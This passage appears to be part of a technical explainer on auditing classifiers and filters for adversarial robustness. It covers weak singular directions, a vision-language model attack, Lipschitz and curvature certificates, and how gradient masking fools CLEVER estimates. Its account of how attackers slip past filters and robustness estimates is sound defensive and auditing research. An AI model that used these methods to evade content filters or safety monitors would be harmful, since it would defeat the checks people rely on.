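If u is a random unit vector in d dimensions, its squared components sum to 1, so its squared component along g averages 1/d. A typical random direction, with its sign chosen to point towards the boundary, therefore reaches it at a distance of about r√d, or 100r with 10,000 input dimensions.

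An attacker limited to a random subspace of m dimensions can do much better than one limited to a single random direction. The best direction within the subspace points along the shadow that g casts on it. The squared length of this shadow averages m/d, so the attacker arrives after about r√(d/m). For 10,000 inputs:

| Dimensions open to the attacker | Approximate step to the boundary |
|---|---|
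| 1 | 100r |
| 100 | 10r |
| 1,000 | 3.2r |
| 10,000 | r |

With 100 dimensions, the best direction available to the attacker is about 84 degrees from g. A step in that direction has 1% of its squared length along the top direction and the rest in directions with a singular value of zero. The attacker still crosses the boundary if the rules permit a step of 10r.

For example, an attacker might be able to alter only a 10-by-10 patch of a 100-by-100 greyscale image. The top direction could require small changes to every pixel, which this attacker can't make. An auditor who rules out that direction still doesn't know whether the attacker can succeed by changing the patch. If the slopes are spread evenly over the image, the attacker needs a step of 10r within the patch, and someone who can paint the patch any shade may well be able to make a step that large.

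As with the toy filter, no step shorter than r can cross a flat boundary in any subspace. It is a mistake to test the top direction, find that the attacker can't use it, and conclude that the rest are harmless because their singular values are small. A curved boundary adds another risk because it can bend towards the input along a direction with zero first-order effect.

### Weak directions inside vision-language models

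An auditor can also compute singular values for the layers inside a network. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) asked in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* whether the weakest directions of these layers help an attacker. They studied Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, three models that answer questions about images. They decomposed each layer's weight matrix rather than the Jacobian from image to answer. The top singular vectors of a weight matrix are the activation patterns that the layer amplifies most, and the bottom ones are those it suppresses most.

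To compare the two ends of the spectrum, they took the activation vector for each token (a piece of text or a patch of the image) just before it entered the layer. They calculated the shares of its squared length that lay along the top ten and bottom ten singular vectors, then averaged each share over tokens. An activation that lies entirely along the bottom ten has a bottom-ten share of 1, and a layer whose smallest singular values are close to zero shrinks it to almost nothing.

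They first ran an existing method, the Blockwise Similarity Attack, which makes a model's internal activations as unlike the original ones as possible. The attack doesn't use singular vectors, but on 100 images it moved activations towards the bottom ten in two kinds of layer in the models' feed-forward blocks. The share along the top ten stayed the same or fell. Because the shares along all directions sum to 1, any growth at the bottom beyond the top ten's loss must have come from the directions in between. The attention layers showed no such pattern.

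Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues then built an attack that deliberately steers activations towards the weakest directions, in layers chosen because they gave the strongest attacks on a validation set. They asked each model what 100 ImageNet images showed, changed the images slightly, and compared the new answers with the originals. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, scores word overlap from 0 to 1, so a lower score means a more successful attack. With a limit of 0.005 on the change to any pixel value, the results were:

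| Model | Layers with smallest singular value below 0.001 | Overlap after the existing attack | Overlap after the weak-direction attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.9% | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.7% | 0.291 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12.2% | 0.228 | 0.221 |

After tuning, the attack on Qwen2.5-VL used only the alignment with weak directions. Steering the model's activations towards the top singular vectors instead changed its answers only a little. The new method made almost no difference for Gemma 3, and rival attacks did slightly better in a few comparisons on Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5.

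The evidence linking near-zero singular values to vulnerability is weak, since it comes from only three models. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the large effect on Qwen2.5-VL to its having the highest proportion of near-zero singular directions, but by their own count LLaVA-1.5 has a higher proportion of layers with near-zero singular values and was affected much less.

An attack that moves an activation into a layer's weakest direction can change the output greatly, even though the layer doesn't amplify changes along that direction. Suppose a layer scales its two inputs by its singular values, 1 and 0.001. The activation (1, 0) passes through unchanged. If an attack upstream turns it into (0, 1), the output becomes (0, 0.001). Almost all of the change in the output comes from the signal lost along the strong direction.

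The study shows that an auditor who looks for unusual activity along a layer's strongest directions can miss a damaging attack, because the activations may have moved to directions that the layer discards. The study did not measure the lowest-ranked directions of the full Jacobian, so it does not show that an image attack can succeed along them.

### Harmful changes that the filter ignores

A classifier can also fail by not responding to a change that should alter its output. Researchers call this excessive invariance. Some of the image classifiers that Jacobsen tested had this fault, as did some classifiers certified as robust.

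The toy filter, whose score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, gives the input (0, 1) a score of −1 and lets it through. Moving this input by 2 along the direction (−0.8, 0.6) gives (−1.6, 2.2), which also scores −1. If content is actually harmful whenever the second number exceeds 2, the move turns harmless content into harmful content without changing the score. The singular value along this direction is zero, so an auditor who ranks directions by sensitivity ranks it last and treats it as the safest.

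The auditor can't detect the problem from any derivative of the score, because the score and its gradient would be exactly the same if the second number had nothing to do with harm. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor needs a separate source of correct labels, such as people who judge the altered inputs.

The auditor also cannot treat every direction with zero sensitivity as a fault, because a good filter should not respond to most changes, including many rewordings that keep the meaning. A linear probe like those Tsatsos trained has zero sensitivity to thousands of directions perpendicular to its weight vector, and to every combination of them. Some combinations may correspond to no prompt that anyone could write, while others may separate a harmless request from a harmful one. The auditor could sample inputs along these directions and have people label the results, but the sample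 would cover only a small part of the space.

Low sensitivity is also a poor target because a filter can be too invariant. A filter that gives every input a score of −1 lets everything through, yet it has a Jacobian of zeros and a perfect robustness certificate for every reachable set. Reducing the singular values of a real filter's Jacobian helps only if the filter still responds to the changes that make content harmful.

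### When the attacker can change only a few inputs

Some attackers can make large changes to a few inputs but can't change the others. Such an attack is closer to replacing a few words in a prompt than to moving within a 2-norm ball. Robustness against it depends on how sensitivity is divided among the inputs, which the singular values do not show.

Two linear filters each have 10,000 inputs and a margin of 2. In the first, one input has a slope of 5 and the rest have a slope of 0. In the second, every input has a slope of 0.05. Both gradients have a length of 5, so each filter has a single nonzero singular value of 5 and a boundary 0.4 away in the 2-norm. An attacker who can change one input by 1 can lower the first filter's score by 5, which is enough to evade it. The same change lowers the second filter's score by only 0.05, so evading that filter takes 40 such changes.

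Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, propose a measure of this difference, the effective perturbation dimension. Let sᵢ be the length of the Jacobian's i-th column, which measures how strongly all the outputs respond to input i. The measure has the same form as Chung and Kim's effective number of directions, with these lengths in place of singular values:

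d_eff = (Σsᵢ)²/Σsᵢ²

It equals 1 when one input has all the sensitivity, 2 when two inputs share it equally, and d when all d inputs do. It is 1 for the first filter above and 10,000 for the second.

Their models are not classifiers. They are fast substitutes for a physics simulation of a heat exchanger, and they predict pressure and velocity from 102 inputs: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature, and the heat flux at 100 points along a wall. Roy and colleagues attacked four designs with differential evolution, which repeatedly recombines candidate changes and keeps the best ones without using gradients. All changes stayed within physical limits. An attack succeeded if it pushed the relative error of the prediction above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 30%, the success rates over 310 test cases were:

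| Model | d_eff | Mean sensitivity per input | 1 input changed | 3 inputs changed | 10 inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.32 | 0.0022 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.93 | 0.0023 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

Ranking the models by mean sensitivity nearly reverses their order of vulnerability to single-input attacks. POD-DeepONet is the least sensitive on average but the easiest to disrupt through one input, because nearly all its sensitivity is to that input. Multiplying the mean by 102 and dividing by d_eff gives a rough minimum for each model's sensitivity to its most influential input. This minimum is about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.019 for S-DeepONet and 0.007 for the other two, which broadly matches the order of the attack success rates. The match is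 weaker at a threshold of 20%, where POD-DeepONet is still the most vulnerable but S-DeepONet is the least.

Roy and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends on both how concentrated the sensitivity is and how large it is. Changing a second or third input adds little to an attack on POD-DeepONet because its other inputs have almost no effect, and its design limits how far the predicted fields can be distorted. S-DeepONet has four or five sensitive inputs, and changing three inputs is enough to disrupt it almost every time.

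They also prove that changing the most sensitive input achieves at least 1/√d_eff of the effect of changing all the inputs by the same amount. The proof relies on the linear approximation and assumes that the Jacobian's columns are perpendicular, which is roughly true for a model with 15,908 outputs. The assumption fails for a one-score filter, where each column is a single number and the effects of separate changes add up, so the guaranteed share falls to 1/d_eff. In the second linear filter above, one input contributes 0.05 of a possible 500, or 1/10,000.

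A high effective dimension can therefore be a weakness against a different attacker. One who can change every input slightly gets past the second filter by changing each by just over 0.004, whereas the first filter withstands changes of almost 0.4. An auditor has to know which changes the attacker can make before deciding whether concentrated or widely spread sensitivity is more dangerous.

A gradient-based test can miss failures even when the inputs are ranked correctly. In S-DeepONet, the wall positions that differential evolution chose most often closely matched those with the largest Jacobian columns (correlation 0.99). But when Roy and colleagues attacked the model by changing three inputs, PGD with 100 steps and random restarts succeeded in only 6% of cases, while differential evolution succeeded in 94%.

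## From a derivative at one point to a bound on a region

A Jacobian at x gives only a linear approximation of the classifier. The remainder is the difference between the classifier and this approximation. An auditor can prove robustness in a region around x if they can bound the remainder throughout that region; otherwise, they have only an estimate.

### The remainder

For a filter with one score g,

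g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ + R(δ)

This equation is exact, because R(δ) stands for whatever the linear terms leave out. Derivatives at x supply the first two terms. The remainder depends on how the gradient changes between x and x + δ:

R(δ) = ∫₀¹ (∇g(x + tδ) − ∇g(x))·δ dt

If the score has continuous second derivatives, the remainder also equals ½δᵀH(x + sδ)δ for some s between 0 and 1, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses this form to bound how far a network's output can move. Because s is unknown, this requires a bound on H throughout the region.

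Consider a filter that blocks an input when its score is above zero, with the score

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 0.1x₁ − x₂²

The margin's gradient is (0.1, −2x₂). At the origin, the margin is 1 and the gradient is (0.1, 0), so the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 1/0.1 = 10. The estimated shortest path runs in the negative x₁ direction, and x₂ appears irrelevant.

The true distance is about a tenth of that. On the boundary, x₂² = 1 + 0.1x₁, so the squared distance from the origin is x₁² + 1 + 0.1x₁. This is smallest at x₁ = −0.05, where it equals 0.9975, so the distance is about 0.999. The nearest boundary points are (−0.05, ±0.997), less than 3 degrees from the x₂ axis, which the sensitivity analysis ranked last.

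The remainder here is −δ₂², which can't be determined from the gradient at the origin. Replacing x₂² with cx₂² leaves the score and gradient at the origin unchanged for every c, but the distance to the boundary is 10 when c = 0 and 0.01 when c = 10,000. The Hessian at the origin would distinguish these cases, but not all others. With x₂⁴ in place of x₂², the Hessian at the origin is zero and the boundary is still about 1 away. Computing derivatives at more inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because the score can curve between them.

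### Bounding the gradient over a region

One way to control the remainder is to limit the slope everywhere the attacker can go. If the gradient's length is at most L throughout a ball around x, then the mean value inequality gives

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

for every step inside the ball. The proof adds up the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ, so the line has to stay in the region. It always does in a convex region such as a norm ball. Luo and colleagues note that on a convex region the smallest valid L, the Lipschitz constant, equals the least upper bound on the gradient norm.

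If the ball has radius r and the margin is m, no step shorter than min(r, m/L) can flip the decision. The formula includes r because L bounds the slope only inside the ball. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) gives a short proof for multiclass classifiers, taking L as a bound on how fast the difference between two logits can change.

In the example, the squared gradient norm is 0.01 + 4x₂². Its largest value in a ball of radius r is at x₂ = ±r, so L = √(0.01 + 4r²). The auditor has to choose r:

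| Radius r of the ball | Gradient bound L | m/L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 4.47 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| 0.706 | 1.416 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| 1 | 2.002 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 10.0005 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A small ball directly limits the certified radius, while a large one includes steep parts of the score that are irrelevant to the nearest boundary. The best r equals 1/L, which gives 4r⁴ + 0.01r² = 1 and r ≈ 0.706. The gradient is unbounded over the whole input space, so a global bound would certify nothing.

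The certified radius is about 71% of the true distance because the calculation assumes the steepest slope in the ball for the entire step, although the slope at the origin is only 0.1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, describes a case with no such gap. If a score's gradient has length exactly 1 in a neighbourhood of the boundary, then near the boundary the score's absolute value equals the distance to it, so the certified radius equals the true distance.

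Fixing one end of every step at x gives a tighter constant. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call it the anchored Lipschitz constant and illustrate it with tanh. At an input of 2, the slope of tanh is about 0.07 and the anchored constant is just under 0.582. The global constant is 1. Only the anchored and global constants are safe to use in a certificate, because dividing the margin by 0.07 would overstate the radius.

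With several classes, the difference between two logits can change up to √2 times as fast as the whole logit vector in the 2-norm. Brau and colleagues therefore divide the margin by √2·L, where L bounds the vector's rate of change, to get a certified radius. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) does the same with a bound that holds only in a ball around the input. For comparison, it also computes a trivial global bound of about 236 for its network, which would certify a radius of 0.003 for a margin of 1.

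Finding the exact local Lipschitz constant is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), so certification methods compute upper bounds on it. Sampling gradients gives a lower bound, which can overstate robustness. Khazem's training method penalises changes in the output under random noise and blur, but Khazem acknowledges that small output changes on such samples do not imply a small worst-case constant.

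### Bounding the curvature

An auditor can also keep the gradient at x and limit how fast it changes. Suppose the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance. At a distance t from x it differs from ∇g(x) by at most Kt, and adding this up along the step gives

|R(δ)| ≤ ½K‖δ‖²

If s is the length of the gradient at x, then a step of length t leaves a score of at least m − st − ½Kt². The decision cannot flip before this expression reaches zero, at

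t = (−s + √(s² + 2Km))/K

Entesari and colleagues derive this formula for any number of classes by taking the smallest result over all rivals to the predicted class.

The Hessian in the example has entries 0 and −2 on its diagonal at every input, so K = 2. With m = 1 and s = 0.1, the certified radius is (−0.1 + √4.01)/2 ≈ 0.951. This improves on 0.706 because the slope now starts at 0.1 and grows gradually. It is still below 0.999 because the formula combines the steepest slope and the strongest curvature as if they lay along the same direction, while in the example they are perpendicular.

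A loose curvature bound can certify a smaller radius than a gradient bound. If the auditor could prove only that K is at most 10, the formula would give a certified radius of 0.437, compared with 0.706 from the gradient bound. Entesari and colleagues show that the curvature-based radius is at least as large as a gradient-based radius r₀ whenever K ≤ 2(m − s·r₀)/r₀². For r₀ = 0.706, that threshold is about 3.7.

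The curvature bound can also prove that an adversarial example exists, without the need to run an attack. A step of length t directly against the gradient brings the score down to at most m − st + ½Kt². If this bound reaches zero for some t, an adversarial example exists at that distance. This happens when s² ≥ 2Km. In the example, s² is 0.01 and 2Km is 4, so this method cannot prove that the boundary is nearby.

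### Curvature bounds for neural networks

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived curvature bounds for deep networks with smooth activation functions and turned them into certificates. They started from the exact problem, which is to minimise half the squared distance from x over all points on the boundary. For any number η, the quantity

min over x′ of [½‖x′ − x‖² + ηg(x′)]

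is a lower bound on the answer, because the added term is zero on the boundary. The minimisation is hard in general. But if every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between −K and K, the expression in brackets is convex whenever η is between −1/K and 1/K, and standard optimisation finds its global minimum. The certificate uses the best η in that range.

In the example, K = 2 allows η = ½. The x₂ terms then cancel, leaving ½x₁² + 0.05x₁ + ½. Its minimum is 0.49875, so the distance is at least √(2 × 0.49875) ≈ 0.999, which is the exact answer. The method gives a tighter bound than the formula because it minimises over the score itself and uses the curvature bound only to guarantee that the minimum is global. However, it has to solve an optimisation problem for every input.

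To find K, Singla and Feizi wrote the network's Hessian as a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term combines how strongly the input affects the layer's units, which counts twice, with how sharply their activation functions bend and how strongly the output responds to them. Replacing each factor with its largest possible value gives a bound that depends only on the weights. For example, the sigmoid's second derivative never exceeds about 0.0962, so a single sigmoid unit with an incoming weight vector of length 3 and an outgoing weight of 10 adds at most 10 × 0.0962 × 3² ≈ 8.7 to the curvature.

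In deep networks these worst cases multiply. Singla and Feizi measured the consequences on 150 correctly classified images of handwritten digits, using sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer. They compared standard training with training that penalises the curvature bound:

| Layers | Mean certified radius, standard training | Mean certified radius, curvature penalty | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, penalty |
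|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.847 | 98.37% | 98.08% |
| 3 | 0.069 | 1.078 | 98.37% | 97.71% |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 1.053 | 98.39% | 97.41% |

Under standard training, the certified radius for four layers is about a hundredth of the radius for two. Much of this drop comes from the bound being loose. CROWN, which bounds slopes instead of curvature, certified an average radius of 0.195 for the same four-layer network. Training with the penalty raised the curvature-based radius more than 200-fold and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so the method works best on networks trained with the penalty.

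Singla and Feizi also combined the penalty with adversarial training, which let them certify 69.79% of test digits at a radius of 1.58 for a two-layer network and 53.19% for a four-layer one. The best rival methods, which propagate ranges of values through the network, reached 44.96% and 44.66%. By default, Singla and Feizi measured the distance only to the class with the second-highest logit. A full certificate has to cover every other class, since a class that ranks lower at x may have a closer boundary. A filter with two outcomes avoids this problem because it has only one other class.

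Entesari and colleagues extended curvature bounds to convolutional and residual networks with a rule for composing layers. In the 2-norm, if an inner function has Lipschitz constant L₁ and curvature K₁, and an outer function has L₂ and K₂, the combination has curvature at most

K₁L₂ + K₂L₁²

When two functions are composed, the outer function amplifies the curvature of the inner one, and the inner function stretches the input step before the outer one acts on it. Repeatedly applying a rule that accounts for both effects gives a bound on the curvature of the whole network.

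They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a network of six convolutional and two fully connected layers. At a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, they certified 49.53% of test images, compared with 36.25% for an earlier method that trained the same architecture using Lipschitz bounds. The certified network was 61.15% accurate. A network with standard training was 79.95% accurate, but none of its images were certified. The loss of accuracy was far greater than on handwritten digits.

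Entesari and colleagues used both kinds of proof on another CIFAR-10 network. They certified 47.16% of test images at the same radius and, by proving that attacks exist for other images, showed that at most 49.74% could be robust. An ordinary PGD attack gave a tighter upper limit, leaving 48.46% correctly classified.

More recent work has looked for networks whose curvature is easier to bound and for bounds that use more derivatives. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) finds that, at random initialisation, Hessian bounds grow much faster with depth in unconstrained networks than in networks with built-in Lipschitz limits. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses the Hessian at x and a limit, M, on how fast the Hessian changes. The remainder after the second-order terms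 is then at most M‖δ‖³/6, which shrinks faster than the earlier remainder as the step gets shorter.

In the running example the Hessian is constant, so M = 0 and the second-order expansion is exact. Their formula still certifies only 0.951, because it maximises the slope and curvature terms separately. They tried solving the combined problem numerically on their own networks and found the modest gains did not justify the extra computation.

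Their experiment used a drone controller with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. To bound its behaviour over a region, they split the region into smaller boxes until the bounds were tight enough. At a tolerance of 0.01, the new method needed about 120,000 boxes instead of 908,000 and took 109 seconds instead of 320. At 0.001, it needed about a quarter as many boxes but took nearly as long, 531 seconds instead of 555. An image can have 150,000 inputs, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

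### ReLU networks are exact inside one linear piece

A ReLU network has no finite curvature bound unless it is linear, because its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Within each linear piece between the jumps, the remainder is zero. A version of the example made from ReLU units is

g = 1 + 0.1x₁ − 2·max(0, x₂ − 0.5) − 2·max(0, −x₂ − 0.5)

When x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5, both units output zero and the gradient is exactly (0.1, 0). Above 0.5, the gradient becomes (0.1, −2). The linear estimate from the origin is again 10, but the true distance is again about 0.999.

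Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, show how to tell whether to trust the linear estimate. They compute two distances from x:

- **To the decision boundary of the linear piece:** the margin divided by the length of its gradient, taking the smallest value over all rival classes.
- **To the edge of the piece:** for each hidden unit, the size of its input divided by the length of that input's gradient, taking the smallest value over all units.

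If the linear estimate puts the decision boundary closer than the edge of the piece, the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the analysis certifies the network only as far as the edge. In the example, the estimate puts the boundary 10 away and the edge is 0.5 away, so the certified radius is 0.5. Certifying a larger radius would require looking outside the piece, because if the slope beyond the edge were 1,000 instead of 2, the network's actual boundary would be only 0.501 away.

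Checking the neighbouring pieces extends the certificate. Within 0.5 of the origin the score stays at or above 0.95, and beyond that it can fall by at most √4.01 ≈ 2.002 per unit, so it stays positive for a further 0.474. This certifies a radius of about 0.974. Croce and colleagues also describe how to improve their bound this way, but the number of pieces to check grows quickly with the radius.

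The pieces are usually small. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, in a newly initialised network, the average distance from an input to the nearest edge is at least a constant divided by the number of units. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) describes this distance as also being at most a constant divided by that number. If both bounds hold, the nearest edge is on average roughly a thousand times closer in a network with a thousand times as many units. In the 2019 paper's experiments, the distance stayed roughly constant during training.

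Croce and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. After normal training, the linear estimate was provably exact for 0.02% of handwritten digits, 0.37% of clothing images and 1.12% of German traffic signs. They then trained networks with a penalty that pushes the decision boundary and the edges of the linear regions away from the training inputs, and the shares rose to 0.20%, 11.22% and 99.97%. For convolutional networks, the shares stayed below 0.1% even with the penalty.

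Croce and colleagues knew the exact distance to the boundary for 12,596 test images in one traffic-sign network, so they could check attacks against it. For 2,330 of these images, the Carlini–Wagner attack found a change at least 10% longer than necessary, and in the worst case it was 235% longer.

Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, also build certificates from the linear piece around an input x. One of them has a closed formula and takes about a tenth as long to compute as earlier methods because it uses only the region near x.

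### When a local analysis does certify

A local analysis gives a certificate if the auditor also knows one of the facts below. The margin is m, the gradient at x has length s, and distances are in the 2-norm:

| What the auditor knows besides the derivatives at x | Certified radius for a one-score filter |
|---|---|
| The score is linear everywhere | m/s |
| The score is linear within distance d of x | min(d, m/s) |
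| The gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance | (−s + √(s² + 2Km))/K |

If the curvature bound holds only within a ball, the result is also limited to that ball. For other norms, s is the gradient's length in the dual norm. For example, when the attacker can change each input by up to ε, s is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes.

Each fact comes from the classifier's structure or weights, and computing more gradients cannot replace it. An auditor can use one division to certify a linear probe against changes to its input activations. But an attacker changes the prompt, and the language model that turns prompts into activations is not linear.

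That model's slope and curvature are harder to bound than those of the networks above. Brau and colleagues note that feed-forward networks made of standard layers other than attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. Language models rely on attention to combine information from different words, so multiplying the layers' constants does not generally give a global bound for them. An auditor must first restrict the inputs to a limited region or change the attention layers.

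## Estimating worst-case sensitivity from sampled gradients

Exact Lipschitz constants are impractical to compute for deep networks, and proven upper bounds are often loose. Luo (2025) notes in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* that even approximating the constant is intractable under a common assumption in complexity theory.

One shortcut is to compute the gradient at hundreds of thousands of points in the ball and use the steepest slope found as the estimate, but this is still local sensitivity analysis.

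### How the CLEVER score works

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the shortcut into a score called CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. Let g be the predicted class's logit minus a rival's, so that g(x) is the margin at x. In the 2-norm, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around x.
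2. Compute the length of ∇g at each point by backpropagation and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this until there are 500 batch maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its endpoint, a, as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
5. Return g(x)/a or R, whichever is smaller.

To cover every rival class, the auditor runs the algorithm once for each and takes the smallest result.

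Step 4 relies on a theorem about the maximum of many independent draws. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a highest possible value. Its cumulative distribution function is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

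where b sets the scale and c the shape. The fitted endpoint a can be higher than any slope in the sample, so the method attempts to correct for the steepest points that it missed.

The theorem's condition can fail for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Weng and colleagues prove that the gradient of such a network has only finitely many possible lengths, because it is constant within each linear piece. If the steepest piece takes up any volume in the ball, a large enough batch will almost always include a point from it. The largest gradient length in each batch is then almost always the same number, which no rescaling can turn into a reverse Weibull distribution.

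Real batches are too small for their maxima to reach the limiting distribution, a reverse Weibull, so the fit was checked empirically. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with a proposed distribution, failed to reject the reverse Weibull for at least 93% of images on every network. However, the test can only assess the batch maxima that the auditor has, so it cannot detect a steep region that no sample reached.

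### How the score compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues tested eleven image classifiers: four for handwritten digits, four for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They set R to 5 and compared each score with the distance at which an attack succeeded. A true lower bound on the distance to the boundary can never exceed that distance. For the ImageNet networks, when the Carlini–Wagner attack had to push each image into a randomly chosen class, the results in the 2-norm were:

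| Network | Mean CLEVER score | Mean attack distance | Images whose score exceeded the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |

"Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks: An Extreme Value Theory Approach" claims that CLEVER was the first robustness score to work for any neural network classifier without depending on a particular attack. The paper acknowledges the Inception-v3 failures but describes the differences as fairly small. It also suggests that an attack distance far above the score may mean that a stronger attack exists, which is a reasonable use for an estimate.

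The score did worse on some of the smaller networks. In 5 of the 33 combinations of network and target class, the mean score was higher than the mean distance of the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the score must have been too high for at least some images. The largest discrepancy was for a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, attacked towards its second most likely class, where the mean score was 0.599 and the attack's mean distance was 0.262. The 5 combinations involved three networks, two of which had no defence.

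Each batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3 on the graphics card used, so 500 batches took about 74 minutes for one image and one rival class. Using 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score, and the paper suggests increasing the number until the score stops changing. But the score can also stop changing because every batch misses the same steep region.

### A staircase that hides the slope

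Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a classifier for which this happens. He put a staircase function in front of an ordinary, easily fooled network:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

The staircase function rounds each input number up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, it reduces the input to 8-bit precision, which barely changes an image. But the function is constant between jumps, so the gradient of the combined classifier is zero at almost every point, and gradients sampled at random points will all be zero.

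The toy filter from earlier sections has the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. At (1, 1) its margin is 2 and the boundary is 0.4 away. Rounding both inputs up adds at most 7/255 ≈ 0.027 to the score, so with the staircase in front of the filter, the boundary is still at most 0.406 away. CLEVER would sample only zero gradients. Dividing the margin by zero gives infinity, so the algorithm would return its cap of 5, about 12 times the true distance.

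CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, and a staircase with jumps isn't one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz while leaving it flat almost everywhere. If a random point has probability q of landing where the gradient is nonzero, then N independent points all miss with probability (1 − q)^N. CLEVER used 500 × 1,024 = 512,000 points. For q = 10⁻⁷,

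(1 − 10⁻⁷)^512,000 ≈ e^(−0.0512) ≈ 0.95

The algorithm therefore has a 95% chance of returning the cap. A 95% chance of at least one hit would take about 30 million points. At the speed Weng and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, sampling that many would take about 41 hours for one image and one rival class. Whoever built the ramps can also make them narrower, which increases the number of points needed.

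The gradient can be nonzero if any one of an image's 150,528 numbers is on a ramp. To keep q at 10⁻⁷, each ramp must take up less than a trillionth of its step, so it multiplies the network's slope along that input by more than a trillion. The true Lipschitz constant would certify a radius of practically zero, but CLEVER would probably return the largest radius it can.

Ramps this narrow are finer than the spacing between most 32-bit numbers, so ordinary software would turn them back into jumps. Goodfellow points out that the problem is general, because any function that isn't constant changes in jumps on a digital computer. Rounding can also hide slopes in a network without a staircase. For example, a sigmoid unit with a very large input has a slope so small that the computer may round it to zero. Goodfellow's practical concern is that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user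 can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

### What the authors' reply rescues

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that the score is for network designers, who know how their network processes its input and can work around a staircase. They used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). BPDA runs the input through the staircase as usual but treats the staircase as the identity function when computing gradients. This works because the staircase's output, h(x), is close to x.

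The test used a 121-layer network and 100 ImageNet images, excluding misclassified ones. One version of the network cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the image as a JPEG. With BPDA, the average scores were 19% to 28% lower than for the unmodified network, so these transformations no longer inflated the score. This largely answers the staircase objection for a designer who knows which layer hides the gradients.

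The reply doesn't test the ramp version or answer the problem it raises. Standard software can differentiate the ramps and returns a gradient of zero without an error. BPDA would help here too, but only if the auditor already suspects that layer. The reply also argues that CLEVER avoids saturated units because it uses logits, and that widely spread samples will probably escape any small region of masked gradients. But using logits avoids saturation only at the output, and the staircase is flat throughout the ball, so spreading the samples doesn't help.

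BPDA also ignores the effect of the rounding. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, cutting them to 3 bits creates steps of about 0.125. An attacker can then push a pixel across a rounding threshold with a tiny change and move the network's input by a full step. The average score for the second most likely class was 0.102, which is less than one step. Even if that score were an exact safe radius for the network behind the rounding layer, it would not be a safe radius for the whole system.

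In the same paper, Weng and colleagues sampled second derivatives and put their estimated maximum into the curvature formula from the previous section. This raised the score for 82% of images when the target was the second most likely class, but for only 24% when the target was a random class. Sampling second derivatives has the same weakness as sampling gradients, because a staircase function also has zero curvature at almost every point.

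### Other forms of gradient masking

A staircase is only one way to cause gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues identified three forms that result from a defence's design, along with an attack on each:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because of a step such as rounding, or because of numerical errors. BPDA replaces that step when computing gradients.
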